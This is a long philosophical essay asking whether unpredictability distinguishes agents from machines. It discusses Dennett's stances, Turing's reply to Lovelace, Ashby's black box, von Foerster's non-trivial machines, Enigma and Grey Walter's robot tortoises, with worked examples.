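# Does predictability separate agents from machines?

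## The claim that machines are predictable and agents are not

People commonly distinguish agents from machines by how predictable they are. An agent is a system that pursues goals based on how it represents the world, though philosophers disagree about whether agency requires more than that. Human beings are the standard example. In the everyday view, a machine does what its makers built it to do, so anyone who knows its function can predict its behavior. A person has reasons and moods that others cannot see, and can surprise even people who know her well. This contrast appears in the philosophy of mind, in writing on artificial intelligence, and in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines.

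The claim reflects two ordinary expectations. A driver expects the car to go left every time she turns the steering wheel to the left. But a friend who agreed on Monday to come to dinner may decide on Thursday to stay at home, and nobody considers that a malfunction. In a message reproduced in the blog post *Anecdotes* (2013), the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby asked whether anyone would want a car that responded correctly to the steering wheel only 95 per cent of the time, and wrote that people often change their minds. He was explaining a distinction that mattered to Heinz von Foerster, another cyberneticist, between trivial and non-trivial machines. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. The output of a non-trivial machine also depends on an internal state, which past inputs have changed. Umpleby counted human beings as non-trivial.

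The 95-per-cent car somewhat weakens the contrast between machines and agents. Its owner cannot be sure which way it will go at a given corner, but nobody would mistake it for an agent rather than a faulty car. When people call machines predictable, they partly mean that machines should be predictable, and they repair or scrap the ones that aren't.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows.

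1. A machine's behaviour follows from its construction and function, together with whatever acts on it.
2. An agent's behaviour does not follow from such things.
3. So observers can predict machines and cannot predict agents, and predictability marks the difference.
4. But machines of sufficient complexity stop being predictable.
5. So either complex machines become agents, or predictability was the wrong mark.

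The premise about machines has a respected precedent in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), where the philosopher John Lucas took our very idea of a machine to be that its construction and the incoming stimuli completely determine its behaviour. The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that behaviour determined in this way can be predicted. But a process may be fixed in every detail while nobody has the data or the time to compute it beforehand.

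Complex machines can be unpredictable. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes the researchers Rahwan and Cebrian, who observe that complex AI agents often do things that even their programmers cannot predict precisely, because the behaviour appears only once the system interacts with the world and with other agents. This observation does not suggest that the programs' behaviour is independent of how they were built.

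The premise that agents are unpredictable is also weaker than it looks. According to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), anyone familiar with a type of agent and with an individual's history can anticipate what that individual will most likely do. The prediction is never complete, because nobody can know or foresee everything an individual goes through. But an observer who had missed some of a non-trivial machine's past inputs would lack information in the same way. Incomplete prediction therefore gives no reason to think that the behaviour of machines follows from what they are and what has happened to them, while the behaviour of agents does not.

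### Necessary, sufficient, or only evidence

How much damage a counterexample does depends on how strong a link between unpredictability and agency someone has in mind.

Unpredictability might be a necessary condition for agency. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, attributes a similar view to a 2003 work by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On Hooker's reading, people attribute freedom to human beings because human behaviour has grown too complex to explain in any other way, so a machine becomes a candidate for agency only when its behaviour is too complex to explain mechanistically. A single predictable agent would show that unpredictability is not necessary. Hooker thinks there could be one, because a robot might act for reasons even if its owner could deduce all its behaviour from its program.

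Unpredictability might instead be sufficient for action, so that anything that can't be predicted is acting. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) comes close to this position by looking at how people use the word "action". People attribute actions to bounded parts of the world, such as an animal's body, whose inner mechanisms they cannot observe or do not understand, and so cannot predict. They don't count sunrises as actions. They once counted thunder and lightning, but stopped when they had a mechanistic account. The thesis adds that no observer could ever explain or predict a truly random event, one that is statistically independent of everything else in the universe, which suggests that all random events are actions, and indeed fundamental ones. If radioactive decay is truly random, each decaying atom acts. Most people would take that as a reason to reject the sufficient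 condition. The history of lightning is another reason, because lightning itself did not change when people learned how it works.

The weakest link is evidential: unpredictability raises the probability that a system is an agent, without settling the matter. The standard rule for updating odds makes the condition exact:

odds of agency after observing = odds before × P(unpredictable | agent) ÷ P(unpredictable | not an agent)

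Suppose that an observer finds 90 per cent of the agents in some collection unpredictable, and 60 per cent of the non-agents. Unpredictability is then 1.5 times as common among the agents, so if the observer initially gives something a 50 per cent chance of being an agent, finding it unpredictable should raise that to 60 per cent. If the collection includes many storms and dice, the ratio falls towards 1 and unpredictability is almost no evidence of agency.

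*Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* (2021) takes a similar position, though about explanation rather than prediction. It holds that behaviour known forces cannot explain supports the assumption of agency, while behaviour they can explain leaves agency possible, because an agent's preferences may be consistent enough for an outside theory to describe them. This is reasonable, but the asymmetry has a limit, because if one result raises the probability of agency, the opposite result has to lower it. In the invented collection above, finding a system predictable would lower the observer's probability that it is an agent from 50 per cent to 20.

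*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that systems with the same outward behaviour can differ greatly inside, which is another reason to keep the evidential claim modest. The paper also mentions artificial agents that follow a "maximum occupancy principle", a rule to try as wide a range of paths as they can. These agents can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward, and their behaviour is far more varied. An onlooker might mistake that variety for a sign of richer agency when it comes straight from the rule.

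The choice among these strengths also affects the dilemma at the end of the argument. Complex machines "become agents" by becoming unpredictable only if unpredictability is sufficient for agency. If it is necessary but not sufficient, they have met one condition and may have to meet others. If it is merely evidence of agency, an observer should take the possibility that they are agents a little more seriously.

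### Predictable to whom, and from what

Unlike a thing's weight, its predictability depends on the observer's information and limited computing power, how far ahead the observer is forecasting, and in what terms. When a friend cancels dinner, her host is surprised, but the friend's sister, who knows about Friday's exam, may have expected it since Monday.

The time horizon can matter even more than the information. In many physical systems a small error in the first measurement grows roughly exponentially. If the error starts at δ₀ and grows at rate λ, then after a time t it is about δ₀e^(λt), and a forecaster who can tolerate an error of size Δ can see ahead for

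T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

In a chaotic system with Lyapunov exponent λ, measuring the starting state ten times more finely extends the prediction horizon by (ln 10)/λ, no matter how precise the instruments already were. Such a system can be deterministic and easy to predict a minute ahead, yet practically impossible to predict a month ahead.

Predictability also depends on the level of description, meaning the set of features the forecaster uses to describe the system. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, but the share of heads in a million tosses will fall between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent about 95 times in 100. *Unpredictability of AI* makes the same point about intelligent systems: people can typically predict overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps, just as they predict common physical processes without following particular atoms. Similarly, the friend's host may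 be quite sure that she will telephone, even though he cannot say what excuse she will give on Thursday.

### In practice, in principle, and at random

A system is unpredictable in practice to an observer who lacks the information or computing power to forecast what it will do. In the short note *Unpredictability*, the philosopher of language Stokhof (2021) gives the example of the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, who could not predict the moves of the computer Deep Thought. Stokhof suggests that any system becomes unpredictable in practice beyond a certain complexity, even if it is strictly deterministic.

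Unpredictability in principle is a much stronger claim, since it means that no observer could forecast the behaviour even from a full description of the system. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) argues for something like this for agents. An agent that comes to believe a prediction about itself can deliberately do the opposite, and the paper concludes that no general algorithm can predict how an agent will behave. This conclusion rules out a single method that works in every case, but many forecasts of many agents could still come true.

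Randomness is also distinct from unpredictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* notes that ordinary speakers use "random" and "chancy" more or less interchangeably, and cites a popular textbook on evolution that also brings in unpredictability. If an event is truly a matter of chance, so that nothing beforehand fixes it, nobody can be certain of it in advance. But an unpredictable event need not involve chance. Kasparov could not predict Deep Thought's moves, although chance need not have played any part in them. *Uncomputability and free will* makes the same distinction in principle, since the agent's behaviour in its model may look random but is not.

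A defender of the original contrast can use this distinction to answer the dilemma, arguing that complex machines are unpredictable in practice but agents are unpredictable in principle, so the machines still do not count as agents. This reply is consistent, but ordinary experience no longer supports the claim about people. A friend's change of plan shows only that her host did not foresee it. Showing that no possible observer could have foreseen it would take a different kind of argument.

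### Opacity

The everyday contrast also conflates the complaint that we cannot see what goes on inside other people with the complaint that we cannot tell what they will do. A system is opaque when we cannot tell what inside it produces its behaviour, and an opaque system can still be predictable. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, recalls Dennett's example of an alarm clock in a motel room. The traveller sets the clock and it wakes him, but he never thinks about how it keeps time, so for him it is opaque yet thoroughly predictable.

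Even a pocket calculator can be unpredictable. Stokhof (2023), in *LLMs and human behaviour*, observes that it produces results its users could not realistically have predicted, although people understand its rules well, having written them. Users can't predict these results because the calculations are too long.

People who depend on a machine may want it to be both predictable and understandable, since it can be one without the other. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) treats these as separate requirements. A system should do what its users expect, and it should do so for intelligible reasons. A weapon might have an excellent record of doing what its operators expected, even though none of them could explain why it did so.

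### Three ways of predicting one machine

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do, using the example of a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to know its next move. From the *physical stance*, the opponent would use the actual state of the hardware and the laws of nature to trace the input energies through the circuits until the machine printed a reply. This would work in principle, but there would be too many variables for any calculator to handle. From the *design stance*, the opponent would assume that the parts and the program work as they are supposed to, and follow the program's instructions to its response. From the *intentional stance*, the opponent would ascribe to the computer goals, such as checkmate, and information, such as the position of the pieces, and then work out the most rational move. This last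 method assumes that the computer is well designed as well as in working order, so a weakness in the program can make the prediction wrong where the design stance would have succeeded.

Dennett reported that the best chess computers of the day had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, but that treating them as rational players still worked often enough to be useful. The premise that complex machines stop being predictable therefore needs a qualification, because a machine may be unpredictable under one strategy and still predictable under another. Complexity alone is not enough to make the second strategy work. Dennett wrote that a physical system can be "so complex, and yet so organized" that predicting it requires ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A storm is complex but lacks that organisation. On this account, whether something is such a system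 depends on the strategies of whoever is trying to predict it. Dennett expressly left aside whether the computer *really* has beliefs.

### Spontaneity

Even so, these distinctions leave part of the everyday contrast intact. When a friend does something unexpected, people often feel that the act came from her, but they don't feel this way about a lottery draw. This raises the question that opens Stokhof's 2021 note: how do we distinguish spontaneity from unpredictability? The history of the word "spontaneous" offers little help. Borsboom (2024), in *Spontaneity in Nature and its Relation to Randomness and Indeterminism*, traces it back to Lucretius's Latin *sponte sua*, "of its own accord", and to Aristotle's Greek *to automaton*, which is related to the English "automaton", a machine that runs by itself.

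Stokhof proposed in 2021 that the key concept is surveyability, meaning whether an observer can take in what a system does, and that determinism is irrelevant. He compared this to Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, where the difficulty is that nobody can survey all of a rule's applications. The proposal explains why people find complex systems unpredictable, but it does not yet identify spontaneity, since a long calculation is also hard to survey.

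In his 2023 note, Stokhof goes further and asks which unpredictable things people are willing to treat as agents. They don't treat calculators as agents, because a calculator's surprises come from rules that people wrote and understand. They don't treat bingo machines as agents either, though these are built to produce outcomes nobody can foresee. Stokhof argues that people value being surprised by one another in ways they can still understand. Human practices have rules, but participants can break them or stretch them in new directions, provided that the others can work out, perhaps with time and effort, why they did so. In conversation, for example, someone might bring up a new but related topic, or a new perspective on the old one.

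Under the proposal, the test is whether an act makes sense after it has happened, rather than whether anyone could have predicted it. A friend's joke can pass even if nobody expected it, but tonight's lottery numbers cannot. However, Stokhof is describing the conditions under which people *recognise* something as an agent, and people have been wrong about that before, for example when they thought an agent caused thunder.

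## Turing's number program and Ashby's box: small machines that observers could not predict

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She said the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remark is an early form of the claim that a machine never surprises the people who built it. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called it Lady Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and tried to answer it.

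Turing did not think Lovelace had misjudged the evidence she had. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had written a year earlier that her remark left open whether engineers could one day build equipment that learns. Turing added that the Engine may have been capable of more than she or Babbage claimed. It was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, it could have mimicked any discrete-state machine, which is one that jumps between definite states, as a digital computer does. If any such machine can originate something, the Engine could have too.

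Turing then took up a version of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", he replied. He explained that often he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry, assuming for example that the voltage at two points was the same, and had forgotten the assumption by the time the experiment was over.

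A surprise caused by the observer's own mistake is little credit to the machine. A shelf that falls because its owner misjudged the screws surprises him in much the same way. But Turing only had to rebut the claim that machines never surprise anyone, and one engineer surprised by his own careless mistake is enough to do that. He expected his critic to answer that the surprise came from a creative mental act on Turing's part and reflected no credit on the machine. Turing replied that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when the source is a person or a book, so the critic cannot hold the point against machines alone.

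Turing's explanation of why people believe Lovelace's objection is more useful. They assume that once a fact is before the mind, so are all its consequences. Yet a programmer can order a machine to find the ten-thousandth prime number without knowing what that number is. Lovelace wrote about what we know how to order a machine to do, and we can know that without knowing what the result will be.

### A program with a thousand units of storage

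Turing's harder example belongs to his reply to a different argument, the argument from informality of behaviour. Nobody can write down rules that cover what a person should do in every circumstance. Someone may have a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, and then through some fault both lights come on together. She may decide that it is safest to stop, and that decision may well cause a further difficulty later. Turing accepted all of this. What he rejected was the reasoning that people build on it:

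1. If each person had a definite set of rules of conduct for regulating his life, he would be no better than a machine.
2. There are no such rules.
3. So people are not machines.

The conclusion does not follow. Rain makes a street wet, but a street can also be wet on a dry day because somebody washed it.

Turing suspected that the argument looks better than it is because it confuses *rules of conduct* with *laws of behaviour*. "Stop if you see red lights" is a rule of conduct, which a person can be conscious of and act on. "If you pinch him he will squeak" is a law of behaviour, a law of nature applied to a human body, and it holds whether or not he has heard of it. If the argument refers to laws instead of rules, it becomes valid, because Turing granted that any machine has complete laws of behaviour, so anything without them is not a machine. The second premise, that people have no such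 complete laws, is then harder to support. We can easily convince ourselves that we have no complete set of rules, but the only way to find laws is scientific observation, and Turing could think of no circumstances in which anyone could say that the search had gone on long enough and there were none.

Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough about the program from these replies to predict its reply to any number they had not tried. He considered a thousand years a reasonable time for the search.

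Some arithmetic shows where the difficulty lies. Sixteen figures allow 10^16 different inputs. At two seconds each, a thousand years of uninterrupted questioning would cover about one in 630,000 of them, so the observer can't simply compile a list and has to work out the rule. The replies do contain enough information for that. Suppose that each unit of storage held one binary digit, which makes 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible programs. If a wrong program's outputs were as good as random, it would match a given reply by luck with probability 10^(−16). The expected number of wrong programs that match nineteen replies in a row is then about

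10^301 × 10^(−16 × 19) = 10^(−3).

On this assumption, nineteen replies, which take less than a minute to collect, would almost certainly be enough to identify the right program for an observer who could test all 10^301 candidates. Nineteen is a rough figure, since real programs are not random and two of them might agree on nineteen values and differ on the twentieth. Still, nobody has the computing power to test every candidate, so the program is unpredictable in practice but not in principle. Turing, who had the program, could have worked out any reply on paper.

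Turing's program certainly obeyed complete laws, but outsiders had no hope of finding them by watching it. Failing to find laws of human behaviour is therefore poor evidence that there are none. It isn't evidence that such laws exist either, and Turing did not claim that it was.

### A generator small enough to work by hand

Turing did not say what his program did with the numbers. A reader can run a much smaller generator of the same general kind with pencil and paper. It takes a number from 00 to 99, multiplies it by 21, adds 17, keeps only the last two digits, and repeats with the result. Starting from 07, the first step gives 147 + 17 = 164, which leaves 64. At every step the generator displays only the tens digit and hides the rest.

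| Hidden number | 07 | 64 | 61 | 98 | 75 | 92 | 49 | 46 | 83 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed digit | 0 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Anyone who knows the rule and the hidden number can find the next digit with one multiplication. If the hidden number is 60, then 60 × 21 + 17 = 1277, so the hidden number becomes 77 and the display shows 7. Someone who knows the rule but missed the start can work out the hidden number from two or three displayed digits. For example, a 0 means that the hidden number is between 00 and 09, and only 07 leads to a number in the sixties, so a 0 followed by a 6 is enough. Two 6s in a row could come from 64 or 69, so a third digit is needed. Three digits are always enough.

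A stranger who sees only the bottom row is much worse off. The digit 6 has so far preceded a 6, a 9 and a 7, so a list of which digit follows which is useless. But the next ten digits are 7, 3, 3, 6, 4, 6, 1, 1, 5 and 3, and each is 7 more than the digit ten places before it, ignoring any tens. Anyone who thinks of comparing digits ten places apart can predict the display from then on without learning about the 21 and the 17. For that observer the generator is predictable but still opaque, like the alarm clock in Dennett's motel room. Designers of serious generators use far larger numbers, chosen to avoid regularities this easy to find.

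### Ashby's box

The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby built a metal box that presented the same problem. He made it in the 1960s while teaching at von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. Thomas Fischer and Andrei Cretu trace its history in a chapter of *Frictions* (2023), edited by Gómez-Venegas. The box has two switches and two lamps, and flicking a switch changes the pattern of the lamps in a way that is very hard to predict. Engineers already knew the practical problem of diagnosing a circuit they could not open, but Ashby was interested in it as a model of how people come to know anything at all. He reasoned that a system seems miraculous to people who can observe only part of it, much as a conjuring trick does to an audience that cannot see everything the conjuror does.

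Two stories describe attempts to work out how the box behaved. Umpleby, in the message that *Anecdotes* reproduces, recalled that Ashby spent many hours on it at his kitchen table after he had built it. This is a little odd, since Ashby presumably knew the wiring, but he may have wanted to see how far he could get without using that knowledge. Von Foerster's story, which Fischer and Cretu quote, is about graduate students who wanted to work with Ashby. He gave them the box and told them to find out by morning how it worked. Von Foerster, who kept late hours, found them filling in tables and told them to forget it, but they said they almost had it. At six in the morning they were still there, "pale and green", and Ashby told them there were 10^126 possibilities.

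The box carries the label "Ashby's Elementary NTM", for non-trivial machine, and Fischer and Cretu think that it probably gave von Foerster the idea for his distinction. In symbols, a trivial machine is a single function, y = f(x), from input x to output y. A non-trivial machine needs two functions, because it also has an internal state z:

y = F(x, z)  and  next z = Z(x, z).

Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, quotes von Foerster's example of a machine that takes letters as input and outputs 0 or 1. In state I, the outputs for A, U and S are 0, 1 and 1. In state II, they are 1, 0 and 0. Entering S also switches the machine to the other state. If the machine starts in state I, an experimenter who enters a row of A's sees only zeros, and a row of U's then produces only ones. An S gives 1, but when the experimenter, by now confident, tries S again, the output is 0. The word USA produces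 111 or 000 depending on the starting state, which von Foerster took as a sign of "different political persuasions".

This machine is deterministic. Nizami points out that each of its two functions, taken alone, is as regular as a trivial machine. Observers can't predict its output only because z is hidden from them.

### How many machines there are

Ashby's students had to find one machine among all those that could have been in the box. Two switches have four settings, and two lamps show four patterns. If the machine has n internal states, a full description is a table with 4n entries, one for every setting in every state. Each entry specifies one of the four lamp patterns and one of n next states, so each entry can be filled in 4n ways, and there are (4n)^(4n) possible tables.

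| Internal states | Entries in the table | Possible tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4^4 = 256 |
| 2 | 8 | 8^8 = 16,777,216 |
| 3 | 12 | 12^12 ≈ 8.9 × 10^12 |
| 4 | 16 | 16^16 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19 |

The first row contains the trivial machines. A student who checked one table per second would finish those in under five minutes. The two-state tables would take a little over six months, and the four-state tables more than 500 billion years.

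Many of these tables describe machines that behave alike. Renaming the states changes nothing that an observer can see, and four states can be named in 24 ways. In 65,536 of the two-state tables, both states give the same lamps for every setting, so these are trivial machines whose second state makes no visible difference. But dividing the four-state count by 24 still leaves nearly 8 × 10^17, far too many to check by hand.

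Von Foerster's own figures do not fit this count. He remembered a box with four inputs, four outputs and four inner states, which gives 1.8 × 10^19 tables, far fewer than 10^126. Ashby had built an earlier black box with four switches and four lamps, which allow sixteen settings and sixteen patterns. If von Foerster was thinking of that one, four states would give 64^64, or about 4 × 10^115, which is much closer but still too small. Fischer and Cretu keep the 10^126 and drop the four states. They note that in any one state the box works as one of the 256 trivial machines, so n states allow 256^n combinations, and 256^52 comes nearest to the figure. A rotary switch common in telephone exchanges had 52 positions. Their formula leaves out the rules for moving between states, which is right if the switch always advances by one position. If those rules could vary as well, seventeen or eighteen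 states would be enough. The telephone switch is an attractive guess, but it depends on one figure from an anecdote whose figures are inconsistent.

Fischer and Cretu then built the machine they had guessed at. They wired 52 randomly chosen trivial machines to the positions of such a switch, so that every flick advanced the switch by one position. The remake felt just as unpredictable as the original, which Fischer had some experience with. They say that an observer would need almost 422 bits to predict it fully, 416 for the wiring and about 6 for the current position, and that without this information the device seems permanently mysterious.

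"Forever" is too strong because the lamps supply the information. Each reading gives two bits, so 208 readings, one for each setting at each position, would supply all 416. An observer who guessed that the box contained a 52-step switch could fill in the table in an afternoon. The students had no such guess. They had to allow for any number of states and any rule for moving among them, and one night was not enough. The particular hardware hardly matters. *The Ashby Box as Situated Object within Context* (Xu and Bacon, 2025) discusses a later hand-held version by Fischer and Hengjie Li, which replaces the electromechanical parts with a microcontroller and is meant to give its users the same experience.

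### What experiments cannot recover

The students were not supposed to open the box. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore made the same restriction a formal rule in a study of thought experiments on machines with hidden states. His experimenter may choose the inputs and record the outputs but may not look at the parts. Nizami reports that Moore compared this to the difference between a psychiatrist and a brain surgeon. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes the experimenter's task as working out which state the machine started in. Moore found that this can be impossible even with the machine's complete table.

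A machine with one lamp, two buttons and four states is enough to show why.

| State | Lamp | Next state after button A | Next state after button B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the lamp is off, so the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. If the experimenter presses A, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, and she can no longer find out which of the two it was in. If she presses B, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3, and she can no longer tell those two apart. She has to press one or the other first, so if the machine started in state 1, no sequence of presses can prove it. With two copies in the same state, she could have found out immediately by pressing A on one and B on the other.

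However, what she doesn't know is the machine's past. If she presses A and the lamp comes on, the machine is now in state 4. If the lamp stays off, it is in state 1. Either way she knows the present state and can use the table to predict every later flash. Moore's result limits what an outsider can learn about a machine's history, and that limit can apply even when she predicts the machine's behavior perfectly.

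However long her record, an experimenter without the table cannot rule out a machine that would have produced the same record but will behave differently on the next press. Such a machine might, for instance, contain a counter that changes its behavior after the thousandth press. She can exclude these cases only by assuming something about the number of states or the type of machine. Even with a complete table, she would not know the mechanism. Ashby pointed out, in a passage that Nizami quotes, that a mechanical device and an electrical one with their central parts covered could remain indistinguishable through any number of tests.

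### Freedom as ignorance of constraints

In *Form*, presented at a typographers' conference in October 1962, von Foerster (1962) drew a philosophical conclusion from machines of this kind. He wanted to rescue the automaton from its reputation as a "predictable, deterministic moron". He argued that freedom is a negative concept. When we call a system free, we mean that it has no constraints, or more precisely that we don't know the constraints that act on it. People who know no celestial mechanics may take an eclipse for the spontaneous act of a supreme being, while a student of planetary motion can set his clock by it. The same student cannot predict the toss of a die, although he knows all the relevant laws, because he can't measure and compute everything that affects it. He can say only that each of the six faces will come up in about a sixth of the tosses.

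Von Foerster then imagined a die that changes its own loading. It contains a thick liquid with a piece of lead suspended in the centre. At first the die is fair, but whenever it lies at rest the lead sinks a little towards the face underneath, and this makes the upper face more likely to come up again. A simplified version gives an idea of the numbers. Start each face with a weight of 1 and add 1 to a face every time it comes up. After n tosses, a face that has come up k times has probability

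(1 + k) / (6 + n).

A four has a 1/6 chance on the first toss. If it comes up, its chance on the next toss rises to 2/7, or about 29 per cent, and after three fours in a row it is 4/9, or 44 per cent. An observer who has watched these tosses will bet on another four, while a newcomer who assumes the die is ordinary will put the chance at 17 per cent. A second die made the same way may come to favour a two. Von Foerster observed that such a die becomes easier to predict with every toss but is hard to treat statistically, because the laws that describe it keep changing.

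This explains *apparent* freedom well, and von Foerster applied it to self-knowledge too. He predicted that automata that could assess their own activity but knew nothing of their internal constraints would boast of their free will. The engineers who had built in those constraints would respond with "a mild, sympathetic smile", which makes sense only if the automata are wrong.

### A mechanism that nobody can find

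Yet earlier in the same talk, von Foerster had made a much bolder claim. A dictionary defined an automaton as a contrivance that acts "as if spontaneously, through concealed motive power". He conceded that somebody with patience and skill might reveal the concealed mechanism. But if we cannot reveal it even *in principle*, he argued, we have to drop the "as if", and the system is truly free and acts of its own will.

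The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled a puzzle from the early days of cybernetics that helps to test this step. At a meeting in January 1945, he and a colleague had to consider two imaginary boxes captured from the Germans, the first of which had exploded when somebody opened it. We can imagine two copies of Ashby's box with identical wiring, one of which contains a charge that destroys the mechanism when anyone lifts the lid. The builder is dead and the plans are lost. On von Foerster's argument, the box with the explosive seems to be a candidate for true freedom while the other is a mechanism, even though their lamps light in exactly the same order. It is hard to believe that the explosive makes that difference.

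He might answer that "in principle" means more than this, and that no possible observation could reveal the mechanism. Moore's experimenter comes closer to that situation. She can't determine the machine's starting state from any sequence of presses, but she can calculate everything the lamp will do next. Her ignorance of the starting state doesn't make the lamp any freer.

One could defend von Foerster further by arguing that if no possible observation could distinguish a free system from a hidden mechanism, there is no fact about which one it is. Some philosophers would accept that, but it does not favour the word "free". If both descriptions fit all possible evidence, the evidence cannot force anyone to drop the "as if", and calling the system a mechanism is just as legitimate. Von Foerster infers what the system is from what nobody can know about it, and his own account of freedom as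 ignorance does not justify that inference.

Nearly thirty years later, in a Paris lecture, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1991) instead located freedom in questions that are undecidable in principle, such as how the universe began. He contrasted these with questions such as whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2, which the rules of arithmetic already settle. He insisted that the complement of necessity is choice, not chance. Only the undecidable questions are for us to decide, he said, and we are responsible for our answers because nothing compels them.

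This later account doesn't depend on an observer's ignorance. A devout man's friends may know exactly what he will say about the origin of the universe, but he has still chosen his answer and must take responsibility for it. However, the account doesn't explain what makes his answer a choice. Even if logic doesn't compel the answer, his upbringing may have caused it. Tossing a coin could also settle an undecidable question, but the coin wouldn't be responsible for the answer. Whatever makes the man's answer a choice must be something the coin lacks, and it probably isn't unpredictability, because the coin is harder to predict than he is.

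### Enigma

Von Foerster hoped that the non-trivial machine would help defend people against being treated as trivial machines, above all in schools. He told of a child who was reprimanded for answering "green" when asked what 2 times 3 is. Fischer (2013), in *Enigmatic mechanisms in defense of the capability to have new ideas*, doubts that the machine can provide this defense. He argues that the non-trivial machine has the same structure as the Enigma, the German military's cipher machine in the Second World War, and that it does not account for human spontaneity, including von Foerster's own in inventing it. Fischer also suspects that the two machines are historically connected through Turing, who helped break Enigma and later knew Ashby, though there is no conclusive evidence of a connection.

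When an operator pressed a key on the Enigma, a lamp lit behind some other letter and the rotors moved, so the same key would usually light a different lamp the next time. The result had to look like meaningless letters to a British listener but be entirely predictable to a German receiver with the same settings, or he could not have read the message. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park then found ways to work out the settings and began to read the messages too, although the machines worked just as before.

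If being unpredictable to an outside observer were enough to make something an agent, the Enigma would have been an agent at Bletchley Park but only a machine in Berlin, and it would have stopped being an agent at Bletchley once the codebreakers succeeded. Turing's number program would have stopped being one for anybody to whom he showed the listing. Neither device had any goals or any picture of the world to act on, and 1,000 units of storage or a few wired wheels were enough to make them unpredictable from outside. Since such simple devices can have this kind of unpredictability, it is not sufficient for agency. If unpredictability does separate agents from machines, it must be a kind that a wiring diagram would not remove.

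## Grey Walter's tortoises and later reactive robots

Anyone with the listing of Turing's number program could work out its replies on paper, but even a complete wiring diagram of the robot tortoises that William Grey Walter built in the late 1940s did not show where a tortoise would go. Walter was a neurophysiologist who studied the electrical activity of the brain at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. He made the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, at home with his wife Vivian's help, and by December 1949 he was showing them to the press. Owen Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, used Walter's unpublished notes and photographs to piece together how the tortoises worked. They were early reactive robots, in which sensor readings drive the motors directly, with little or no planning.

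Walter suspected that the brain's abilities come less from the number of its cells than from the richness of their connections. He calculated that 1,000 elements could be connected in about 10^300,000 ways. That is roughly right if each element either acts or doesn't act on each of the other 999, which gives 999,000 possible connections and 2^999,000 patterns. He could not build anything that large, so he tried two elements.

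### Four rules

Each tortoise had two vacuum tubes, two relays, two motors and two sensors. Walter (1953) writes in *The Design of M. Speculatrix* that the gears of the first one came from old clocks and gas meters. A photoelectric cell was mounted on the steering column, so it always pointed in the same direction as the front wheel, which pulled the machine. The shell hung on a rubber mount and closed a switch whenever it touched something or the floor sloped. Four rules connected these sensors to the motors.

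| Sensors register | Driving motor | Steering motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | half speed | full speed | loops across the floor while the eye scans the room |
| Moderate light | full speed | off | runs on with the wheel fixed at its present angle |
| Bright light | full speed | half speed | swerves away |
| Contact or slope | switches between half and full | switches between full and half | turns and pushes until free |

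The last rule overrides the others because contact makes the circuit oscillate about once a second, and the tortoise cannot steer by the light while this happens.

People who watched the tortoises saw behaviour that seemed much richer than four rules. The machines hurried towards lamps and then circled them, got around furniture, and jigged in front of mirrors. In a story from Walter's book *The Living Brain*, repeated in the historical compilation *M. speculatrix*, an old lady felt that one was pursuing her, so she ran upstairs and locked her door. In 1950 the BBC titled its newsreel about them "Bristol's Robot Tortoises have Minds of their Own". The film ends with Elsie making straight for the hutch, and Holland concludes that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for that shot.

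### Free will "in the sense of unpredictability"

Walter did claim free will for his tortoises, as popular accounts such as IEEE Spectrum's *Meet the Roomba's Ancestor* report, but in a narrow sense. *The Living Brain* lists the attributes that a model animal should have in some measure, including one, between curiosity and goal-seeking, that Holland quotes as "free-will in the sense of unpredictability".

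Walter's demonstration used the puzzle of Buridan's ass, in which a donkey starves between two equally attractive bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. He released a tortoise at the same distance from two equal lights. It went to one, veered off when the light became too strong, and then went to the other. A typed caption from his institute explains that the tortoise's rotating eye sees one light before the other. This breaks the tie, so that "by the scholastic definition" the creature appears to have free will.

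A tortoise can break a tie between two lights and still be predictable. In a discussion reproduced in *M. speculatrix*, Walter said that the tortoise first visits the light it sees first. If so, anyone who knows where the eye is pointing can predict which light that will be. Suppose that the lights stand 30° either side of straight ahead, and that the eye turns anticlockwise, as Elsie's did. It will reach the left-hand light first only if it starts in the 60° between them. If every starting direction is equally likely, an observer who doesn't know where the eye is pointing can still predict correctly five times out of six by always choosing the right-hand light.

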